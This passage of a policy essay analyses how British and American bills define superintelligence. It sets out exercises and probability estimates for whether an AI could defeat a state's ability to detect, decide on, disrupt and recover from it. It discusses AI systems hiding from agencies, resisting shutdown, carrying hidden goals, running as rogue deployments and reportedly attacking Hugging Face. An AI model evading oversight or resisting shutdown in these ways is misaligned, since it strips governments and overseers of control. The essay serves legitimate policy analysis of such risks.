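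Decision-making is the least familiar function to measure, and may be where states are weakest. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* lists what makes large cyber incidents harder to prepare for than terrorist attacks or natural disasters, including little warning, great uncertainty, inexperience and the wide mix of organisations that must respond. Serious and minor incidents often begin the same way, so officials find it hard to judge how strongly to react. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, argue that policymakers should set up a framework for such decisions while AI that can plan and carry out cyber attacks is still emerging. The decision-makers in an exercise should be the people who would sign the real order, since a deputy who has trained for the role may decide faster than a minister who hasn't.

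The disrupting exercise uses a harmless program in place of the AI. The program won't resist being switched off, so the result shows only how quickly officials, companies and foreign governments can act unopposed. Inspectors should therefore treat the state's score on this function as a best case.

Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents*, already recommend that government agencies exercise their response plans and record the lessons. Inspectors could add an AI adversary to these exercises.

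Based on RAND's budgets, twenty trials with human teams for comparison would cost up to $20 million at OC3, $200 million at OC4 and $20 billion at OC5. The OC5 trials are impractical because the thousand people an OC5 team requires already work in secret for governments. Inspectors could realistically measure teams in the three lower categories and extrapolate to the higher ones, or persuade a government to lend them an OC4 team.

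An AI that practises hiding from an agency in these exercises may get better at it, so the inspectors should use copies that they delete afterwards, and nobody should train later models on the records.

### Combining the results

Suppose the exercises show that the AI defeats each function 30% of the time. If the functions fail independently, and the state keeps control as long as any one of them works, the state loses only when all five fail together:

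$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

This is about 0.2%, well below the 1% line in the example clause. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of some shared cause that disables all five functions at once. The chance that they all fail becomes

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.102$$

or about 10%. Almost all of this comes from the shared cause, so improving any one function would hardly help.

One possible shared cause is a single AI supplier. If the agency that watches for trouble, the ministers' advisers and the technicians who restore services all use the same company's AI, one fault or hidden goal in that AI could affect every function. The earlier dispute between Karnofsky and his critics about whether the defenders' AI would stay on their side has practical consequences here. Other possible shared causes are a telephone network, a cloud provider, and a false belief that everyone in government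 holds.

Five separate exercises can't reveal a shared cause of failure, because each measures only one function. Each function might fail in 30% of its tests whether the failures happen on the same days or on different ones. Inspectors have to run all five functions together against the same AI to tell the difference. If a shared cause occurs 10% of the time, they would need about 29 joint exercises to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An easier first step is to list every supplier, network and piece of software that more than one function depends on.

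The calculation also assumes that any one function is enough to save the state. Usually it isn't, because a government can't decide to stop something it hasn't detected. Sometimes one function is enough, since technicians who rebuild a system as part of routine maintenance might remove an AI that nobody had noticed. The same five scores lead to very different results under different assumptions about how the functions depend on one another.

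| What the state needs in order to keep control | Chance of losing it, functions independent | With a 10% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 0.2% | 10% |
| Either the first four together, or recovering alone | 23% | 31% |
| All five | 83% | 85% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, though recovery also works better when someone knows what happened. Whoever writes the rules has to settle this structure before testing, because afterwards each side will argue for the row that suits it.

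The scores are uncertain too. If the AI defeats a function in 6 of 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If all five functions were at the low end, the 0.2% estimate would fall to 0.002%, and if all five were at the high end, it would rise to 5%. Both extremes are unlikely, but they lie on opposite sides of the 1% line. Under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" approach, an AI whose plausible range reaches above 1% would count as over the line until more trials narrowed the range. This seems right for a ban, since clearing a dangerous system is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one.

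RAND's scores for what attackers can do describe a single operation, but repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. An AI with a 0.24% chance per attempt that made 100 independent attempts a year, about as many as a leading state's standard operations, would have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure is too high if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, as it often would. Even so, the estimate should cover everything the AI could try within the period in the clause, rather than a single attempt.

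### Which state

Most of the 30% figures in this example would differ by country. RAND quotes estimates that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations. In 2020, the US Department of Defense had at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training. An OC5 operation costing the full $1 billion would exceed North Korea's estimated annual budget. These figures are for attack, and defence may be distributed differently, but a similar gap between rich and poor states seems likely.

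A law can handle this by naming its own country's authorities, as the British bill does. But an AI able to act across borders may then be legal on one side of a border and banned on the other, which is the usual drawback of a contest definition.

Using the weakest state in the world as the benchmark would catch dangerous systems early, but it would also catch systems that are only a nuisance. A state of 12,000 people may have no specialist staff, and a competent criminal gang might defeat several of its functions. Calling an AI superintelligent because it could do the same would discredit the law. Using the strongest state would set the benchmark too high, since an AI might hold out for years in a dozen weaker countries and remain legal.

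For a ban meant to prevent lasting loss of control, the most important places are those where the AI could keep running. The benchmark could therefore be the weakest state that hosts enough computers to run the system at scale, together with whatever help its allies would realistically send. It would need regular review as data centres spread to new countries.

### Secrecy

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on the public record will therefore underrate states as attackers, which makes an AI look equal to a state's hackers too soon. Because most successful intrusions stay secret, the estimate will also overrate states as defenders, which makes an AI look less threatening than it is. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

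Inspectors with security clearance could correct some of this, but the agencies that know the real figures are also the ones being tested. An agency that fails to detect an AI in half its exercises has a strong incentive to dispute the method or ask for easier conditions next time. The scores can't be published either, because a list of the functions at which a state fails most often would help its enemies.

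The obvious compromise is to follow the NRC's approach, publishing the kinds of test and keeping the numbers in restricted documents. Developers would at least need to know their own system's score and its distance from the threshold, so some of their staff would also need clearance. Outsiders would have to trust the result, which is a drawback for a ban that depends on public support.

### From beating an agency to displacing a government

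States often lose contests with one another. According to a *Washington Post* report that RAND cites, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Attackers have broken into American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme and Google, all of which had invested heavily in security. None of these breaches displaced a government, and neither did Madoff's fraud.

Time accounts for part of the gap, because a government that loses control usually gets another chance to regain it. Suppose an AI defeats all five functions in the first week, and the state then has a 5% chance each week of regaining control. The probability that the AI keeps control for the remaining 51 weeks of the year is $0.95^{51}$, or about 7%. If the weekly chance is 10%, this falls to about 0.5%. The calculation assumes that each week's attempt is independent, and it fails if the AI has taken away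 what the state needs to try again, such as communications or the loyalty of its officials. A one-week exercise can't show which situation holds, so some of the recovering exercises should be long and start after the defenders have already lost.

The other part of the gap is the work of governing. To replace a government, an AI would need people to pay it taxes, follow its orders and accept its decisions. A ban aimed at loss of control doesn't need so high a threshold, because an AI that no police force or army can switch off is out of control even if ministers still run the schools and hospitals. The threshold should fall between defeating one agency and replacing the state, at the point where all the authorities together can't stop the system within the period the law sets.

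Results against a single agency should therefore change only the estimate for the function tested. If an AI finds twice as many flaws in government software as the state's own specialists, the inspectors should lower their estimate of how well that state detects and recovers from an attack. They would have learned nothing about whether its cabinet can decide in time or whether a foreign government would agree to turn off the computers.

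## Writing the comparison into a statute

In the wording their sponsors have published, the British and American bills of September 2026 define superintelligence without specifying a probability of escape, a time limit or a number of copies. The British definition depends on what an AI could do to four named authorities. The American one combines a comparison with human ability and a test of whether the AI could overpower humanity. Inspectors would have to prove whatever the wording requires, so even small differences in it matter.

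### The British definition

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for their own bill. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security risks. In October they proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) describes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

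ControlAI wrote the draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The definition in the bill as introduced, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs from the draft only in referring to an AI's "capability", rather than "capabilities", to neutralise or circumvent the authorities. The change should have no effect, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 the singular normally includes the plural.

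ControlAI's draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers", which would include a spam filter that learns from its users. The rest of the definition does not mention intelligence, tasks or human ability, so the threshold depends entirely on what the system could do to the authorities.

The system must be able to neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert them, or render them ineffective. Any one of these is enough, so the weakest sets the threshold. "Neutralise" suggests defeat, but a burglar who avoids the police has circumvented them. The clause would cover burglars' tools if it didn't also require that the system be able to cause "serious damage" to national security through this ability. The draft doesn't define serious damage.

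A single human could meet that test. Kim Philby, a senior officer in Britain's foreign intelligence service, passed secrets to the Soviet Union for years. He circumvented and subverted the intelligence services and seriously damaged national security, using ordinary human abilities and extraordinary access. The draft doesn't specify what access the AI starts with, so an AI no cleverer than Philby might count as superintelligent if an agency gave it the same access.

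"Displace" is the only verb that might cover the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If a government lets software take over policing, the software has arguably displaced the police without defeating anyone. A prosecutor would still have to show that this could seriously damage national security, which would be difficult while crime was falling.

The four authorities are the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police. Parliament, the courts, the Bank of England and the financial regulators aren't on the list. An AI that deceived a regulator for 16 years, as Madoff did, would not meet the definition by doing that alone.

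The draft also doesn't specify whether the AI must be able to overcome one authority or all four. The word "authorities" is plural, but the plural normally includes the singular, so one is probably enough. If so, an AI that could disable a single police force's computers for an afternoon might qualify, provided a court thought the damage serious. If the AI must be able to overcome all four, it would need to be nearly capable of defeating the state.

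The draft's list of precursor skills counts only what an AI can do without meaningful human direction, but the main definition of artificial superintelligence has no such condition. A hacking tool directed by soldiers could therefore meet the definition if it was built to disable foreign military networks and was equally able to disable British ones. The prohibition binds the Crown, so Britain's own intelligence services could not legally build such a tool.

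The draft does not criminalise activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. A laboratory in California could build a system that meets the draft's definition without committing an offence, unless someone in the United Kingdom directed the work or a substantial part of it took place there.

### The kill-switch amendment and Sobel's speeches

The earlier kill-switch amendment would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI, it defined superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This is narrower than the bill's definition because an AI would have to be capable of all three, and of doing at least the first autonomously. The definition also names no institutions, so a court would have to decide whose oversight counts and what upending international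 stability means.

Loose wording is more tolerable in an emergency power than in a criminal offence, because a minister who orders a shutdown by mistake can reverse the order and compensate the owner.

Sobel's descriptions of superintelligence differ from both texts. Writing for PoliticsHome, he called it "smarter and more capable than our top safety engineers and national security apparatus", which compares its performance with that of organisations. Pinsent Masons reported that when he introduced the bill, he described an entity "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". The bill's definition includes none of these abilities.

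The speech could still affect the law. Since the House of Lords decided *Pepper v Hart* in 1992, British courts have been able to consult clear statements by a bill's promoter when the text is ambiguous. A developer accused over a narrow hacking tool could cite Sobel's speech and argue that Parliament meant something much more general.

### The American definition and its versions

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September, when it did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have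 to reintroduce it.

An AI is illegal if it meets either of the definition's two criteria. The performance criterion compares the AI with human ability, and the disempowerment criterion covers AI that could overpower humanity. Published descriptions of both criteria vary. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, date from the announcement. Cappelletti's article and Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describe the text that the sponsors introduced later that month.

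| Description | Performance limb | Disempowerment limb |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow human governments |
| Stan, 25 September | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
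| Cappelletti, 23 September | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Can plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

Most people use "AGI" for an AI that only matches humans across a broad range of tasks, so the summary's wording would ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. The wording also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. Today's leading models probably meet this test already if "human" means an average adult, since AI can forecast about as well as professionals, finish software tasks that take an engineer a week and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The sponsors probably don't intend to ban those models permanently. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about "medical breakthroughs".

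The later wording, as Stan describes it, requires the AI to be better than humans in "most" domains or tasks. This is stricter, but it still leaves "human" undefined, and nobody can tell whether an AI wins at most tasks without a list of tasks. Suppose a list has ten fields with ten tasks each. An AI beats humans at all ten tasks in four of the fields and at four tasks in each of the other six. It wins 40 + 24 = 64 of the 100 tasks, but it wins a majority in only four of the ten fields. Because the wording says "or", winning most tasks is enough to make the AI illegal. If an official then adds 30 tasks that humans still do better, the AI wins only 64 of 130, or 49%, and becomes legal.

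The phrase about the US government in the summary's disempowerment limb is ambiguous. "Including by" could introduce an example of disempowering humanity, so that overthrowing the government would be enough, or only a method, so that the AI would have to disempower everyone else too. "Undermining" sets a low bar on either reading, since a successful disinformation campaign undermines a government. Neither Stan nor Cappelletti mentions the US government in describing the introduced bill's definition. If the sponsors removed the phrase, the limb now requires an AI to be able to defeat all of humanity, which is far harder to meet.

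### Four definitions and three imagined systems

Three imagined systems show how far these definitions differ from one another and from Google DeepMind's. The first is a general AI that matches a competent professional at nearly all desk work and runs as a single copy at human speed. The second is a million copies of that AI working together well. The third can disable police and military networks but do nothing else. The table uses the 3 September summary for both parts of the American definition.

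| Definition | One human-level system | A million coordinated copies | Narrow network-disabling system |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bill | Only with unusual access | Probably | Yes, unless it must overcome all four authorities |
| American performance limb | Yes | Yes | No |
| American disempowerment limb | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind | No | Probably not | No |

The DeepMind definition probably covers none of the three. A million copies running day and night do about 4.4 million person-years of work a year, enough to match the working hours of 10,000 experts over ten years in about eight days. But each copy is only a competent professional, while DeepMind's human group can hand a problem to its most brilliant member. The copies would lose at tasks like Go, where extra workers barely help, and the definition requires superiority at virtually all tasks. This is a serious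 gap in a ban meant to prevent loss of control, because Karnofsky warned about just such a large population of human-level AIs.

A million copies is far fewer than Karnofsky had in mind, so it is unclear whether they could disempower humanity.

The single system and the million copies are the same AI, so training it might be legal even though running it on enough hardware might create a superintelligence. The British draft makes it an offence to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system, so it could apply at that point. But a company that sells access to the model may not know that a thousand customers' copies are cooperating, and the draft doesn't specify whether those copies count as one system.

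Only the British text clearly covers the narrow system. Covering it suits the bill's purpose, because a government that can no longer use its police and army has lost much of its power to control anything else, though the word "superintelligence" fits such a system badly. The American performance limb allows the system, however dangerous, because it does only one thing well.

### Whether the performance limb makes the other redundant

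An AI is illegal if it meets either part of the American definition, so the disempowerment part adds only systems that could overpower humanity without matching human performance. Under the summary's wording, there are probably very few such systems. To disempower everybody, an AI would have to plan, persuade people, earn money, write software and deal with opponents, and an AI that can do all this already matches humans across a broad range of tasks.

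The exceptions are narrow, destructive systems, such as one that can design a lethal virus and trick somebody into releasing it. The introduced bill seems to leave more room for them. It adds "destruction", which takes fewer skills than seizing and keeping power, and it requires the AI to win in "most" domains, so more systems fall outside the performance limb.

American courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant. A developer's lawyers could argue that Congress must have set a high threshold in the performance limb, because a low one would already cover everything the disempowerment limb covers. "Human" would then have to mean the best humans, or perhaps human organisations. Even if Congress intended the disempowerment limb as a safety net, including it might lead courts to read the performance limb more narrowly.

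The lawyers could also cite *Bond v. United States* (2014). A woman spread toxic chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's lover, and prosecutors charged her under a law whose definition of a chemical weapon covered almost any harmful chemical. The Supreme Court refused to apply the law, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. Judges might be equally reluctant to call a competent office assistant a superintelligence. The sponsors could reduce this risk by making the limbs separate offences with separate names, so that a judge has no reason to interpret one by reference to the other.

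### The case for a lower threshold

People who prefer to compare AI with individuals want the ban to take effect early. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, an AI that could do a year of one person's work would need about 16.6 more doublings, or five years, to do the 100,000 person-years of the smallest DeepMind group. This estimate depends on the same weak assumptions as before, but even a fraction of five years would help a government that has to train inspectors and negotiate with other countries.

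An individual baseline is also cheaper to test, and a mistake in setting it is easier to correct. A legislature that finds it has banned AI too early can raise the threshold, but if it acts after an AI is already out of control, it may be unable to change anything.

These are good reasons for the law to act when AI reaches the level of one human, but weaker reasons for a permanent ban at that level. If the performance limb covers products that millions of people use, Congress will probably add exemptions or refuse to pass the bill, and prosecutors may ignore it. The bill already has a milder early rule, which would pause work on advanced AI (systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations) until a new department has set its rules. After that, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter, Stan reports. So early oversight doesn't depend on calling human-level AI superintelligent.

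### Vagueness and prison sentences

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, thinks superintelligence has no workable definition. Gizmodo called the word "nebulous" in its report on the Sanders bill. The table above lends Ball's view some support, since the four definitions give conflicting results for every system in it. But they conflict partly because they were written for different purposes. The drafters of the British bill fear a threat to the state, while Google DeepMind's researchers wanted a way to measure progress, so their definitions would differ even if both were precise.

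The objection is stronger when applied to punishment. Under the British draft, an individual who develops superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Under the American bill, an individual could get up to 20 years and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but a prosecutor in a nuclear case can point to a device or a measured quantity of enriched uranium.

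American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, or that lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Workers in one place earned many different rates, and it was unclear where the locality ended. A law against exceeding "human cognitive performance" has the same two faults, because human performance varies widely and the law doesn't specify which humans to use for the comparison.

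The Supreme Court found part of a federal sentencing law too vague in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), and courts could find the same of contest definitions. The law gave longer sentences to people with previous convictions for crimes that presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime and then estimate how dangerous it was. The Court found this too uncertain, although it accepted that juries can judge whether what a defendant actually did was risky. A court deciding whether an AI could disempower humanity would also have to imagine the event and then guess its odds. Exercises against a described state would give the court actual evidence to judge.

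British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they must read it compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights where possible, and can declare it incompatible otherwise. The Convention requires criminal law to be clear enough for people to foresee what will make them liable, so the courts would probably read "circumvent" and "serious damage" narrowly.

Requiring a guilty state of mind only partly makes up for an unclear definition of superintelligence. The British draft punishes work that somebody intends as a step towards superintelligence, or does in reckless disregard of that risk. To use the draft's defence, defendants must show that they had no such intention, couldn't reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence. But engineers can't judge whether their work risks creating a superintelligence if they don't know what counts as one. Companies'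 use of the word doesn't settle the definition either, since Microsoft used the phrase "medical superintelligence" when it announced a diagnostic tool and nobody would prosecute it for that.

A vague definition does not protect a developer whose AI has already disabled the police, because American courts are traditionally reluctant to let defendants argue that a law is unclear in other people's cases when it plainly covers their own. But a ban has to work before that happens, while it is still unclear whether the law applies.

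### Making the developer prove safety

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, debated Ball publicly in late 2025. Tegmark would regulate AI the way governments regulate medicines, by requiring companies to demonstrate safety first. A medicines agency judges the manufacturer's evidence and refuses approval if it is poor, so it doesn't need a legal definition of a catastrophic drug.

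Requiring developers to show that a system is safe before approval avoids having to define superintelligence, but the law still needs to specify which systems require approval and how safe is safe enough. For loss of control, a developer would presumably have to show that institutions could stop the system. The law would therefore still compare the system with institutions, but as a safety standard, and the main change is who bears the burden of proof.

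That change can reverse the result. Suppose inspectors run 20 full exercises and the AI fails to escape control in any of them. The highest chance of escape that is still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

If a statute bans systems with more than a 1% chance and the prosecutor has to prove that a system exceeds that threshold, the system stays legal when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%, the same evidence keeps the system off the market. The second rule is better for harms that can't be undone, although it delays many systems that are in fact safe.

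Under the British draft, a developer can't escape conviction by showing that the work followed a code of practice or was meant to be beneficial, and a court assessing recklessness must ignore precautions that only manage the risks of a finished superintelligence. These rules make sense if nobody knows how to control such a system. But if someone later finds out how, Parliament would have to amend the Act, whereas the *Statement on Superintelligence* includes conditions for ending its prohibition.

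The American bill uses both approaches. It would permanently ban superintelligence and require companies developing less capable AI to submit their plans to the new department and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call. Ball's objection therefore applies far more to the ban than to the licensing rules, and a drafter could rely mainly on the licensing rules.

### Wording an institutional threshold

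A prohibition based on loss of control could avoid many of the problems above with wording like this:

> (1) An AI system is prohibited if there is more than a 1% chance that it could keep operating for 12 months against the lawful efforts of the relevant authorities to stop it.
>
> (2) "Relevant authorities" means the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police, acting together and with the help that other states would realistically give.
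>
> (3) An assessment must cover all the copies that the person controlling the system could run, working together, with the access to networks, money and people described in Schedule 1.
>
> (4) An assessment must assume that the authorities have the legal powers and AI tools described in Schedule 2.

The words "acting together" make clear that one authority is not enough. The 12-month requirement excludes brief outages, and the first schedule prevents disputes over whether to imagine the AI in Philby's job. Under subsection (3), one copy of an AI has the same legal status as a million copies if its developer has the hardware to run a million. The narrow network-disabling system would be legal under this statute unless it could stop the authorities from recovering for a year, so ordinary weapons and computer-crime laws would have to cover it.

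A jury would still struggle with subsection (1), because it would have to be sure, to the criminal standard, that a chance nobody can observe directly is above 1%. Prosecutors could more easily prove that a developer kept running or developing a system after officials ordered it to stop. The British draft already provides for such suspension notices, but ignoring one carries at most two years in prison, compared with life for developing a superintelligence. A drafter could move the heavier sentence to the offence of ignoring a notice.

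## Setting earlier triggers and deciding who judges

A ban that sets its limit at the abilities of a firm or a state needs triggers below that limit, because an AI that has reached it may already be beyond its developer's control. At each trigger, officials must inspect, restrict or halt the work. A useful trigger can be measured with existing tests and leaves officials enough time to act.

Warnings alone aren't enough. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that more robust "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without their developer's permission, would become much more plausible within months. Nobody had a legal duty to act when the warning came out, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

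### The British precursors

ControlAI's draft of the British bill sets its triggers through "precursors", which are computing power, four skills and one kind of research.

The computing part sets up a reporting system. The home secretary would designate the main suppliers of AI computing power, and each would have to record who its customers are, how much they use and, where it knows, what for. Any supplier that suspects a customer of breaking the Act would have to report it. The draft doesn't cap computing power, but inspectors could use the records to estimate how many copies of an AI a developer could run.

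The four skills, which count only if the AI can use them without meaningful human direction, also describe some ordinary products.

| Skill | What the AI can do | A product that might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Break into computer systems or networks | Software that tests a company's defences by attacking them |
| Manipulation | Get people to do things likely to cause serious harm | A companion chatbot that cuts its users off from their friends |
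| Acquiring money | Obtain or control enough funds to buy equipment, services or staff | A trading program |
| High-risk technology | Design, make or obtain weapons and similar dangers | Software that designs military drones |

The draft's trigger is improvement in any of these skills. It sets no level for them and does not compare them with a human baseline. If someone's work leads to a "material improvement" in one of the skills, the court presumes a substantial risk that the work could help to develop superintelligence. An improvement is material if an expert in AI evaluation would call it meaningful. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor must then show that the developer gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have.

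An AI that goes from hopeless to poor at hacking would therefore raise the same presumption as one that goes from excellent to unmatched. General improvements count too, because a model that reasons and writes code better will usually hack better. Nearly every new leading model would probably trigger the presumption. The draft addresses this by directing the home secretary to require precautions, such as filtering the training data and identifying general abilities that are likely to improve the four skills. It is unclear whether any company could take these precautions and still produce a better general model.

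The rule for intentional work is harsher, because work designed to improve one of the skills counts as work designed to facilitate superintelligence and so could bring a life sentence. Read literally, the rule covers a security firm that trains an AI to find holes in its clients' networks before criminals do.

A trigger based on a level would avoid most of this, and the draft already contains one. If the home secretary reasonably believes that a skill has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, he or she may issue an emergency direction ordering a developer to stop or change its work. The developer need not have broken any rule. If the criminal offences also used levels, a developer could compare its test results with a published figure before starting a project.

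The remaining precursor is automated AI research. Anyone who intentionally pursues AI that can do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy" commits an offence, with the same penalties as for superintelligence. An AI has material autonomy if it shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could comply by having an employee sign off each important stage, whether or not the employee understood the work.

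This is still probably the draft's most valuable trigger, because AI that speeds up AI research shortens the time between every other trigger and the limit. It may also be the hardest to set in time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), it found that Anthropic's models are accelerating AI progress.

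### The MIRI treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence by comparison with humans but bases its limits on computing power, so an inspector would never have to apply the definition. The treaty would prohibit training any AI with more than $10^{24}$ operations, require approval and monitoring for training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

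These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training its equivalent. The American bill's temporary pause begins at $10^{25}$, ten times the treaty's limit. MIRI's researchers urge caution mainly because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI, and because the harm from setting the limit too high would be enormous. Better algorithms and data also let the same amount of computation produce a more capable AI each year.

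If progress in algorithms halves the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, then two years after the treaty is signed, a legal run of $10^{24}$ operations would produce what takes $8 \times 10^{24}$ today, twice DeepSeek-R1's total. The treaty therefore also restricts research on algorithms that advance AI towards superintelligence and on anything that would make cheating harder to detect. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce these research limits. Counting chips is easier than monitoring research, because chips are expensive and come from few factories, and a leading AI needs thousands of them.

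The treaty's trigger has a big advantage over any test of skill, because an AI can't hide how many operations its training took. But the treaty allows people to keep using existing models, and its cap on training doesn't limit how many copies of them run together. Inspectors would monitor how chips are used, but running an approved model would be allowed. If a large population of today's AIs could already do serious damage, the treaty would not prevent it. MIRI's researchers believe their plan would have worked if governments had adopted it when they wrote it, and warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

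### How much warning a trigger gives

For a trigger based on ability, the drafter can calculate the warning time. Suppose that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every $d$ months, and that the trigger is a fraction $f$ of the benchmark. The warning is

$$W = d \times \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

A trigger set at one eighth of the benchmark leaves three doublings before AI reaches the benchmark. At the 3.6-month doubling time from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, that is about 10.8 months of warning.

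The answer depends a good deal on the period over which METR measures the trend. The first three rows below use doubling times that METR (2026) published in January.

| Trend | Doubling time | Warning from three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 19 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 11 months |

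Measurement error shortens the warning further. If an AI's true ability is $e$ times what the test shows, it reaches the trigger $d \times \log_2 e$ months before anyone notices. METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, from differences between the humans who set the times, is similar. The worst case is Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

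| Source of error | True ability may be higher by | Warning lost | Left of 10.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 2 times | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Differences between people | 2.3 times | 4.3 months | 6.5 months |
| Top of the interval for Opus 4.6 | 5.5 times | 8.9 months | 1.9 months |

Delays in testing also use up some of this time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR doesn't have the staff to test every important model. Developers also use models internally before releasing them. If inspectors first see a model three months after it exists and need two weeks to test it, the 6.5 months in the middle row shrink to 3. To keep 10.8 months despite these delays, the trigger would have to be set at about one thirty-sixth of the benchmark instead of one eighth.

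This calculation assumes a steady trend, which has been a poor assumption lately. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous record holder, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, the top of the predicted range.

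Naam argues that these figures make AI look far more capable than it is, based on a comparison of benchmark estimates with new data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a benchmark-based trigger might be reached 18 months too early, or more if AI's performance on real work also improves more slowly, as Naam believes. METR partly agrees, reporting that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

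The right measure depends on what the trigger guards against. Breaking into a network is like a benchmark task because the attacker knows whether it worked and can try again, so benchmark results are a reasonable basis for a hacking trigger. A trigger for AI replacing firms should use data from real work, which companies would have to hand over.

More basically, a clause that places a trigger at one eighth of an organisation has to say whether it means one eighth of the total hours or of the longest piece of work that people can't easily split. METR's time horizon measures only the second, and METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Suppose the benchmark is ten people working for a month, or about 1,670 hours. One eighth of that is about 210 hours, which AI would reach in about nine months on the current trend. But if the ten people work side by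 side on separate pieces, the longest piece is one person's month, or 167 hours. One eighth of that is 21 hours, which AI has already passed.

For a research field or a state, neither version is measurable yet. Even in January's test suite, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Nobody has a set of tasks that take years. A drafter who wants a firm or state as the limit will have to rely on other signs, such as the number of copies of a model a company can run, the company's progress in automating research, and the results of exercises that test AI against single functions of the state.

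### Evidence that misleads

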